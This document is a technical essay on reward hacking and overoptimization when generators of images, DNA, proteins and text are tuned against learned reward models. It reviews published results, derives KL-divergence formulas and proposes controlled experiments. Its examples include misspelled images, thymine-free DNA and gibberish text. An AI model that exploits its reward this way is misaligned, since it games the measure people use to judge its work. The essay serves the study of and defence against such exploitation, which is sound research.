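The strongest evidence of gradient-based hacking with discrete outputs comes from protein design. Wang and colleagues trained a generator to write amino-acid sequences that would fold into a given shape, and rewarded predicted stability. Without a KL penalty, the median stability predicted by a held-out network rose from −0.544 to 1.108, but the share of sequences predicted to fold into the right shape fell from 90.9% to 34.1%. With the penalty, median predicted stability was almost as high, at 1.095, and 91.8% of sequences were predicted to fold correctly. These are all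 computer predictions, but such a large drop in correct folding at nearly the same predicted stability is hard to explain except as exploitation of the reward.

### Which combinations have evidence

The table sorts these experiments by output and gradient access. "Empty" marks a combination for which none of them provides evidence.

| Output | Reward gradient | Optimizer | Observed exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
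| Images, continuous | Yes | DRaFT, ReFL | Loss of prompt alignment and diversity |
| Images, continuous | No | Policy gradient (Black and colleagues) | Misspelled number words in the picture |
| Images, discrete tokens | Yes | ReDGE, one image at a time | CLIP scores far out of line with other judges |
| Images, discrete tokens | No | Policy gradients | Distorted objects, blur |
| DNA and proteins, discrete | Through a relaxation | DRAKES | Less accessible DNA, misfolded proteins |
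| DNA, discrete | No | Policy gradient | DNA without thymine |
| Text, discrete | As a guide to token swaps | Search (Kwa and colleagues) | A high-scoring string of nearly random tokens |
| Text, discrete | No | Policy gradients | Endless reviews, gibberish |
| Text or DNA, continuous | Either | Any | Empty |
| One image generator in continuous and discrete versions | Either | Any | Empty |

Some kind of exploit has been found in every combination for which we have evidence, so neither continuity nor gradient access is necessary for reward hacking. They could still make it worse, but we can't tell by comparing the rows, because the rows differ in their rewards, generators and amounts of optimization.

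### A comparison that would isolate continuity

A good test of continuity would compare a latent diffusion model with a second version that rounds each number in the finished latent to the nearest of L fixed levels before decoding. Everything else, including the reward model, stays the same. Comparing Stable Diffusion with Janus-Pro wouldn't be a fair test because they also differ in size, training data and decoder. Since the rounding happens after the last denoising step, the KL divergence between denoising paths has the same formula in both versions of the latent diffusion model. Rounding can reduce the divergence between the finished outputs but not increase it.

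The number of rounding levels, L, is worth varying. For Stable Diffusion 1.4's latent of 16,384 numbers, 4 levels allow 32,768 bits of choice and 256 levels allow 131,072. If hacking depends on the number of bits, as Fort's results suggest, it should increase gradually with L, and 256 levels should allow nearly as much hacking as no rounding. If continuity itself matters, hacking should jump between the finest rounding and none.

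Coarse rounding will probably spoil some images before any reward training, so the generator may need a little retraining on rounded latents. The experimenters should also use human comparisons of images made before reward training to check that the reward model is about equally accurate on the rounded and unrounded versions. Otherwise, they could mistake an effect of the reward model's accuracy for an effect of continuity.

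Each version then needs one run with gradients and one with scores only. For the rounded version, the gradient can skip the rounding step, much as DRAKES uses real letters for the score and weights for the derivative. That gradient becomes less accurate as the levels get further apart, so less hacking in this run could come from either discreteness or an inaccurate gradient. The two score-only runs avoid this problem, so they are the cleaner test of continuity.

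Human judges should compare tuned images with untuned ones for the same prompts. If people prefer the tuned images in a share w of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model converts this into a gain on the reward model's own scale, and the remainder is undeserved:

undeserved gain = proxy gain − log( w / (1 − w) ).

For example, a proxy gain of 1 point predicts that the tuned images will win 73% of comparisons. If they win only 60%, the deserved gain is 0.41 and the undeserved gain is 0.59. This method would count invisible exploits as well as visible ones, since an invisible change raises the score without winning any comparisons. It requires the reward model's score gaps to predict human choices correctly on untuned images. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 55% one would take about 1,500 comparisons per version, at 5% significance and 80% power.

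I expect people to disagree about whether to match the runs by proxy gain or KL divergence, so it makes sense to report both. If rounding makes deserved and undeserved gains equally hard to get, the rounded version would look safer at equal KL but no better at equal proxy gain.

If continuity is responsible, the unrounded version should have more undeserved gain even when both versions learn from scores alone. If gradient access is responsible, the gradient runs should have more undeserved gain with or without rounding. Similar results in all four runs would suggest that the reward model has flaws any of these optimizers can exploit. They would not show whether rewards are easier to exploit for images than for text, because every run makes images. That would require a similar pair of continuous and discrete generators for text or DNA.

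## Whether language-model overoptimization curves hold for diffusion models

For language models, a simple formula gives the gold reward as a function of the KL divergence. It predicts fairly well how far one can optimize against a given reward model before real quality starts to fall. If the formula also described diffusion models, one could use its coefficients to directly compare how exploitable image and text rewards are.

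### A reward model in place of people

The formula comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. Then they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

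Because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, they worked with its square root, d = √KL. The change in gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α mostly determines the initial rise, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. This β is not the KL penalty coefficient, which has the same symbol. The second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds there.

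The formulas in "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" came from trial and error, not theory, so how well they predict new data matters more than how well they fit. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), still held when tested up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and β was smaller for larger proxies. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

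### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/(2β), with a peak gold reward of α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β·log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak gold reward of β·exp(α/β − 1).

The exponential makes the second peak hard to locate. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats, so a small error in the fitted β can double the amount of training that looks safe.

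Dividing d and the gold reward by their values at the gold reward's peak eliminates the coefficients. If u is the rescaled d, the rescaled gold reward is u(2 − u) for best-of-n and u(1 − log u) for reinforcement learning.

| KL relative to its value at the peak | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
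| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | −195% | 0% |

Best-of-n should thus lose all its gains at four times the KL of the peak, and reinforcement learning at e² ≈ 7.4 times. These ratios can be tested on image generators without knowing α or β. They also hold if the measured KL is too large by a constant factor, because the factor cancels.

### Later fits to language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tests the reinforcement-learning formula on algorithms that train the language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO is the best known of these algorithms. The researchers used three of them to train models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

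The win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Some weakly constrained runs peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. These results therefore support a rise and fall in d but don't show which of the two formulas is right. Both formulas also eventually fall below zero, which a win rate can't do.

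The original study left the effect of the number of comparisons rather vague. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took this up with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold reward. That highest gain grew roughly as

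a + b·√(log M).

The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variance when the labels always favored the answer the gold model scored higher, and about 95% to 96% when noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit just as well. The law also describes only the height of the peak, so the fit is not evidence about the shape of the decline.

Aouad and colleagues do have a theory behind their law. Suppose that gold rewards under the reference model follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the optimized model has a KL of at most K. For any t > 0, a standard inequality limits the gain in gold reward to K/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t makes this σ√(2K). The comparisons impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of 2M draws from a bell curve lies at most about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above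 the average. Together the two limits give

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) ),

where p is the share of answers that are suitable for a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second limit takes over at about 13 nats, and going further can't help.

This argument doesn't require the outputs to be text. On the same assumptions, increasing M from 300,000 to the 1.17 million comparisons used for the image reward model HPSv3 would raise the data limit by only 5%. However, the theory treats the quality of each output as an independent draw, so comparing two outputs gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalize from one picture to similar ones, and this generalization also makes them get some pictures wrong.

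### Which part of the curve should carry over

The initial rise probably carries over to images. Suppose that the proxy and gold scores of the reference model's outputs jointly follow a bell curve, with correlation ρ and standard deviations s_proxy and s_gold. Reweighting the outputs by exp(λ · proxy) raises the average gold score by λ·ρ·s_proxy·s_gold, and the KL divergence is λ²·s_proxy²/2. Eliminating λ gives

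gold gain = √2 · ρ · s_gold · d.

This is linear in d, with slope α = √2·ρ·s_gold. It depends only on the scores, so it should be as good an approximation for images as for text.

The line never turns down, so β must reflect some departure from the bell curve. Gao and colleagues similarly find that when a proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, optimizing it gives less gold reward than expected, but always some. They attribute the decline mainly to reward models becoming unreliable on outputs unlike their training data. If continuous outputs make rewards easier to exploit, image rewards should have a larger β for the same α.

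The shape of the decline is less certain, even for text. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider answers that are simply right or wrong. If the scores of both kinds follow bell curves, best-of-n first improves and then deteriorates when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more variable scores. The turn comes at roughly

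n* = exp( (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2·(s_wrong − s_right)²) ),

where μ is the average score and s the standard deviation. If right answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the turn comes at about 260 samples when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3, and at about 270,000 when it is 1.2.

The calculation would work equally well for images that do or don't match their prompts. It also allows for three other patterns, including steady improvement and steady decline, so the familiar hump isn't guaranteed for any particular reward. And since the share of right answers can't fall below zero, the curve must eventually flatten, which a quadratic never does. (Heavy-tailed errors would add another exception.)

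### What a nat means for an image

The horizontal axis is a bigger problem. If two generators use the same Gaussian noise level σ in a denoising step but predict different means, the KL divergence for the step is

KL = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (2σ²).

Suppose the tuned generator shifts every value of a 512 by 512 colour image by one level (1/255), as in the linear example. The squared length of the shift is 786,432/255² ≈ 12.1. This invisible change adds about 605 nats of KL divergence at σ = 0.1 and about 60,000 at σ = 0.01. By comparison, the whole best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues covered a range of 10 nats.

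"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that a change unrelated to the reward can increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Images allow many such changes. If a generator slightly alters the grain of its images during training, KL could rise by hundreds of nats while the images look the same. The gold reward might therefore peak at a KL that has little to do with how much the reward influenced the images.

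With a deterministic sampler, σ is zero, so the two generators always produce different images from the same starting noise. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that KL is infinite when the optimized model gives some probability to an output that the reference model can't produce. The KL between the denoising paths is therefore infinite, but the KL between the finished images can still be finite because the starting noise is random.

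Even with a stochastic sampler, the KL between denoising paths is only an upper limit on the KL between finished images. The chain rule gives the difference:

path KL = image KL + average KL between the ways of reaching the same image.

The second term is zero only if both generators reach a given image by the same routes with the same probabilities. Papers also differ in which quantity they use. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) defines its penalty over finished samples. Diffusion-DPO, the image version of DPO, constrains the whole path, as *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains.

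The path KL also depends on a setting that has no counterpart in text. Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-BoN*, describe a common way to make a deterministic flow model stochastic without changing the distribution of its images. It adds noise of size a·√(t/(1 − t)) at time t, where t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, and corrects the direction of each step to compensate. One can choose a freely. Putting their update rule into the Gaussian formula shows that, for the same two networks and the same partly denoised images, the path KL is proportional to

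(1 + a²/2)² / a².

Rawal and colleagues used a = 0.3 in search experiments and a = 0.7 in training. The path KL is 3.8 times as large at a = 0.3, so a peak at 20 nats with a = 0.7 would be at about 77 nats with a = 0.3, even if the generators were unchanged.

A constant factor like this doesn't affect whether the formulas fit. Replacing KL with 3.8 times KL leaves the shape of both curves the same but changes α and β, so coefficients from different projects can't be compared directly.

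A factor that changes during training would distort the curve, and the sampler's weighting gives a reason to expect one. The sampler weights a given difference between the networks' predictions in proportion to (1 − t)/t, which is 0.11 at t = 0.9, when the image is mostly noise, and 19 at t = 0.05, near the end. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) found in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the early steps largely determine which kind of image appears and the late ones add fine detail. The path KL therefore gives much more weight to changes in detail. If training alters the composition first and the texture later, the path KL will grow faster for the same visible change as training goes on, and the gold reward will look flatter than it would if plotted against visible change.

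Jena and colleagues plotted reward against a KL measure for two image generators trained with the reward's gradient. Their penalty sums squared differences between noise predictions without the weights, so its values aren't in nats. The best penalty strength differed about a hundredfold between the generators. Stable Diffusion 1.4 did best at 0.1 and broke down at higher values, while SDXL still made good images at 10. They were studying the loss of variety, and the plot has no gold reward.

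### An exact KL for best-of-n

Best-of-n avoids these difficulties. For each image, let F be the share of the reference model's images that score lower. For a single draw, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n·F^(n−1), so

KL = average of log( n·F^(n−1) ) = log n + (n − 1) · average of log F.

The average of log F is −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

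This formula is the same for images and text. It requires only that the score varies continuously, so that ties don't occur. It gives a KL of 1.8 nats for n = 16, 3.6 for n = 96, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 8.0 for n = 8,192. The selection depends only on the finished image and doesn't alter how the generator reaches it, so the KL between paths equals the KL between images. The formula also holds for deterministic samplers.

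Ties are a practical concern, though. Rawal and colleagues had a vision-language model rate images from 1 to 10, and the highest score was tied for more than 80% of prompts. For about 30% of prompts, at least 20 candidates shared it. If a fifth of the reference model's images get the top score, choosing at random among them gives a KL divergence from the reference model of at most log 5 ≈ 1.6 nats, however many images one draws. The formula gives 3.6 nats for a hundred candidates, so in this case it is only an upper limit, which is how Wahi states it.

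### What image experiments have measured

No published study appears to have fitted either formula to a diffusion model with a gold reward. Several studies have measured some of the quantities needed for such a fit.

In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the effect of reward model size. They trained vision-language reward models with 1 to 26 billion parameters to predict whether one image was better than another, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. They then trained two image generators on this reward with ReFL, a gradient method. Human raters checked whether the images contained the elements in the prompt.

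| Reward model | Accuracy on unfamiliar image pairs | FLUX.1-dev, human-rated | Seedream-3.0, human-rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

All ten tuned generators scored above their starting points, and larger reward models mostly gave better results, as they did for language models. But the table has only one human score per training run and no KL divergence, so it can't show where quality peaked or whether it had begun to fall.

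Wu and colleagues used the variance of the reward late in training to detect hacking. With the smaller reward models, nearly all images received similar rewards, which they interpret as the generator settling on a narrow set of high-scoring outputs. With the 26-billion-parameter model, the rewards stayed varied. Low variance is a reasonable warning sign, but the reward is a probability, so it also has little room to vary once it is close to 1. If the average reward is 0.99, the standard deviation can't exceed 0.1, whether the images are excellent or hacked. A larger reward model may keep its variance only because high scores are harder to get from it.

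The results also differ from the language-model study in how the gains vary with generator size. Switching from the 8-billion to the 26-billion reward model improved the full Seedream-3.0 by 3.2 points and a version a fifth of its size by 1.8, whereas the larger generator in the language experiment gained less from optimization. The comparisons aren't equivalent, because the language experiment changed only the generator while the Seedream one also changed the reward model, but the difference is a reason not to assume that all the language-model patterns transfer.

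Rawal and colleagues used ImageReward to select images from the generator Wan 2.1 by best-of-n. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch of candidates, then stayed flat for the rest of the five-minute budget. They suspect overoptimization, in which selection quickly reaches a narrow range of high-scoring images that the reward can't distinguish from one another.

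The proxy score stayed flat here, whereas with language models it kept growing roughly in line with √KL. Normally distributed scores would also have produced further gains. If batches contain eight images, as the experiment's settings suggest, the expected gain from the best of 64 such scores would be 65% larger than from the best of the first eight. ImageReward therefore seems to have something like a ceiling for these pictures. A ceiling alone doesn't imply that quality falls. If the top images all score about the same, choosing among them is nearly random, and the gold reward would probably level off as well, which neither formula allows for.

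As further evidence, Rawal and colleagues point out that ImageReward improved by 270% when it was used for both selection and evaluation, compared with 40% for HPSv3. These percentages mean little, because adding 1 to every ImageReward score would reduce the improvement to 67% without changing any selection.

Other judges better show whether selection does harm. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used several rewards to select the best of 96 images from FLUX.1-dev, then had the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the results out of 100.

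| Selected by | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting images by aesthetic score lowered their CLIP scores, and selecting by CLIP score lowered their aesthetic scores. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. But Gemini's evaluations favored the selected images in every case, so by that measure the optimization hadn't gone too far. On a benchmark that checks specific requirements, however, choosing the best of 64 by aesthetic score reduced accuracy on textures from 0.63 to 0.58. An aesthetic score ignores the prompt, so accuracy on the prompt's requirements may decline from the start instead of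 rising first.

These experiments also stop close to the reference model. Best-of-96 sampling reached a KL divergence of only 3.6 nats, and the best-of-195 experiment with discrete image tokens reached 4.3. If the gold reward for images peaked at 6 nats, then by the best-of-n formula it would be at 95% of its maximum at 3.6 nats and still rising.

In reinforcement learning on text, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It slowed training but did not increase the gold reward at a given KL. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that an adaptive KL penalty reduced reward hacking in an image generator, with fewer pictures on blank white backgrounds, while rewards stayed high. The penalty seems to have done more there than early stopping would.

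However, the same paper quotes results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore that leave the question open. The penalty raised ImageReward slightly, from 1.24 to 1.28, and lowered PickScore from 23.41 to 23.31. A run without the penalty might have had a similar ImageReward if training had stopped at a PickScore of 23.31. Both runs scored well above the untuned generator's ImageReward of 0.87.

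The choice of judge can matter more than differences of this size. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a single image from a version trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from an object detector. People found the trained version ahead by 5.5 points in a first check and 6.5 in a second. Compared with people, each automatic judge favoured the method that had been optimized against a similar model. On the images from the first check, a judge built on another object detector put the gap at almost twice what people saw. A vision-language judge, similar to the model that had picked the best of 16, found no gap.

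### An experiment with a gold reward for images

A direct test would copy the language-model design with one image generator, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

1. Take a large vision-language reward model as the gold reward and let it compare about 300,000 pairs of images from the untuned generator. Train proxies of several sizes on these comparisons, some of them on smaller samples. In the language experiment, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so the samples should be larger than that.

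2. For best-of-n, generate 8,192 images for each of 128 prompts and score them all with every proxy and with the gold reward. The same images then give the results for every smaller n. Fit the formula up to n = 1,000 and write down the prediction for n = 8,192 before looking at the rest. This takes about a million images. Bhatnagar generated 258,048 in about 100 GPU-hours, so the cost would be around 400.

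3. Train the generator against each proxy, once with policy gradients and once with the reward's own gradient, without a KL penalty. Save the generator regularly and continue well past the peak. Jena and colleagues needed 32 GPU-hours per run, so five proxies, two methods and three repetitions would take about 1,000.

4. Calculate the path KL of every saved generator with the same stochastic sampler and the same noise setting, including those trained with a deterministic sampler. Also train a classifier to tell tuned images from untuned ones, which gives a lower limit on the KL between finished images. If the ratio between the two limits stays about the same throughout training, the path KL is probably a usable axis.

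The gold reward is the weak point, because it may share the proxy's adversarial directions as well as its biases. A hidden pattern that fools the proxy would then raise the gold score too, which would make β look too small and hide the effect being tested. Many projects evaluate with held-out reward models, as *ReCAST* (2026) does, but several popular reward models are versions of CLIP, so the gold model should come from a different family than the proxies. People should also compare images from several points on each curve, and the experimenters should rescore the images after blurring them slightly. If the gold score drops sharply for tuned images but not for untuned ones, that would suggest the gold model was also fooled.

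Tests should compare the formulas with alternatives, including a quadratic in KL and a curve that rises and levels off. The results for direct alignment algorithms show that a hump isn't enough to identify the formula. Checking for the ratios of 4 and 7.4 would be a stricter test, if the runs go far enough for the gold reward to return to its starting value.

The best-of-n formula seems more likely to transfer to diffusion models, at least over the range tested in text, because its KL divergence is known exactly and it depends only on the distribution of scores. But a successful transfer would provide little evidence about adversarial examples, because best-of-n rarely finds them.

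Comparing methods at the same proxy score is more informative. In text, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. If gradient training of an image generator gave far less gold reward than best-of-n at the same proxy score, it would have to be exploiting errors that best-of-n rarely finds. Those errors could still be visible, such as extreme colours, which is another reason for the blurring test. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 8,192 is about 3.8 standard deviations above the average, so the comparison can't extend beyond that.

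One could compare images with text by running the same experiment on a language model, using proxies that agree with their gold reward as often as the image proxies do. The two values of β wouldn't be comparable, because a nat of path KL in a diffusion model isn't equivalent to a nat of KL in a language model. The shortfall in gold reward at a given proxy gain would be comparable if both experiments rescaled their scores as the original one did. It measured gold reward in standard deviations of the scores of the untuned model's outputs, and calibrated the proxy to predict the gold model's choices.
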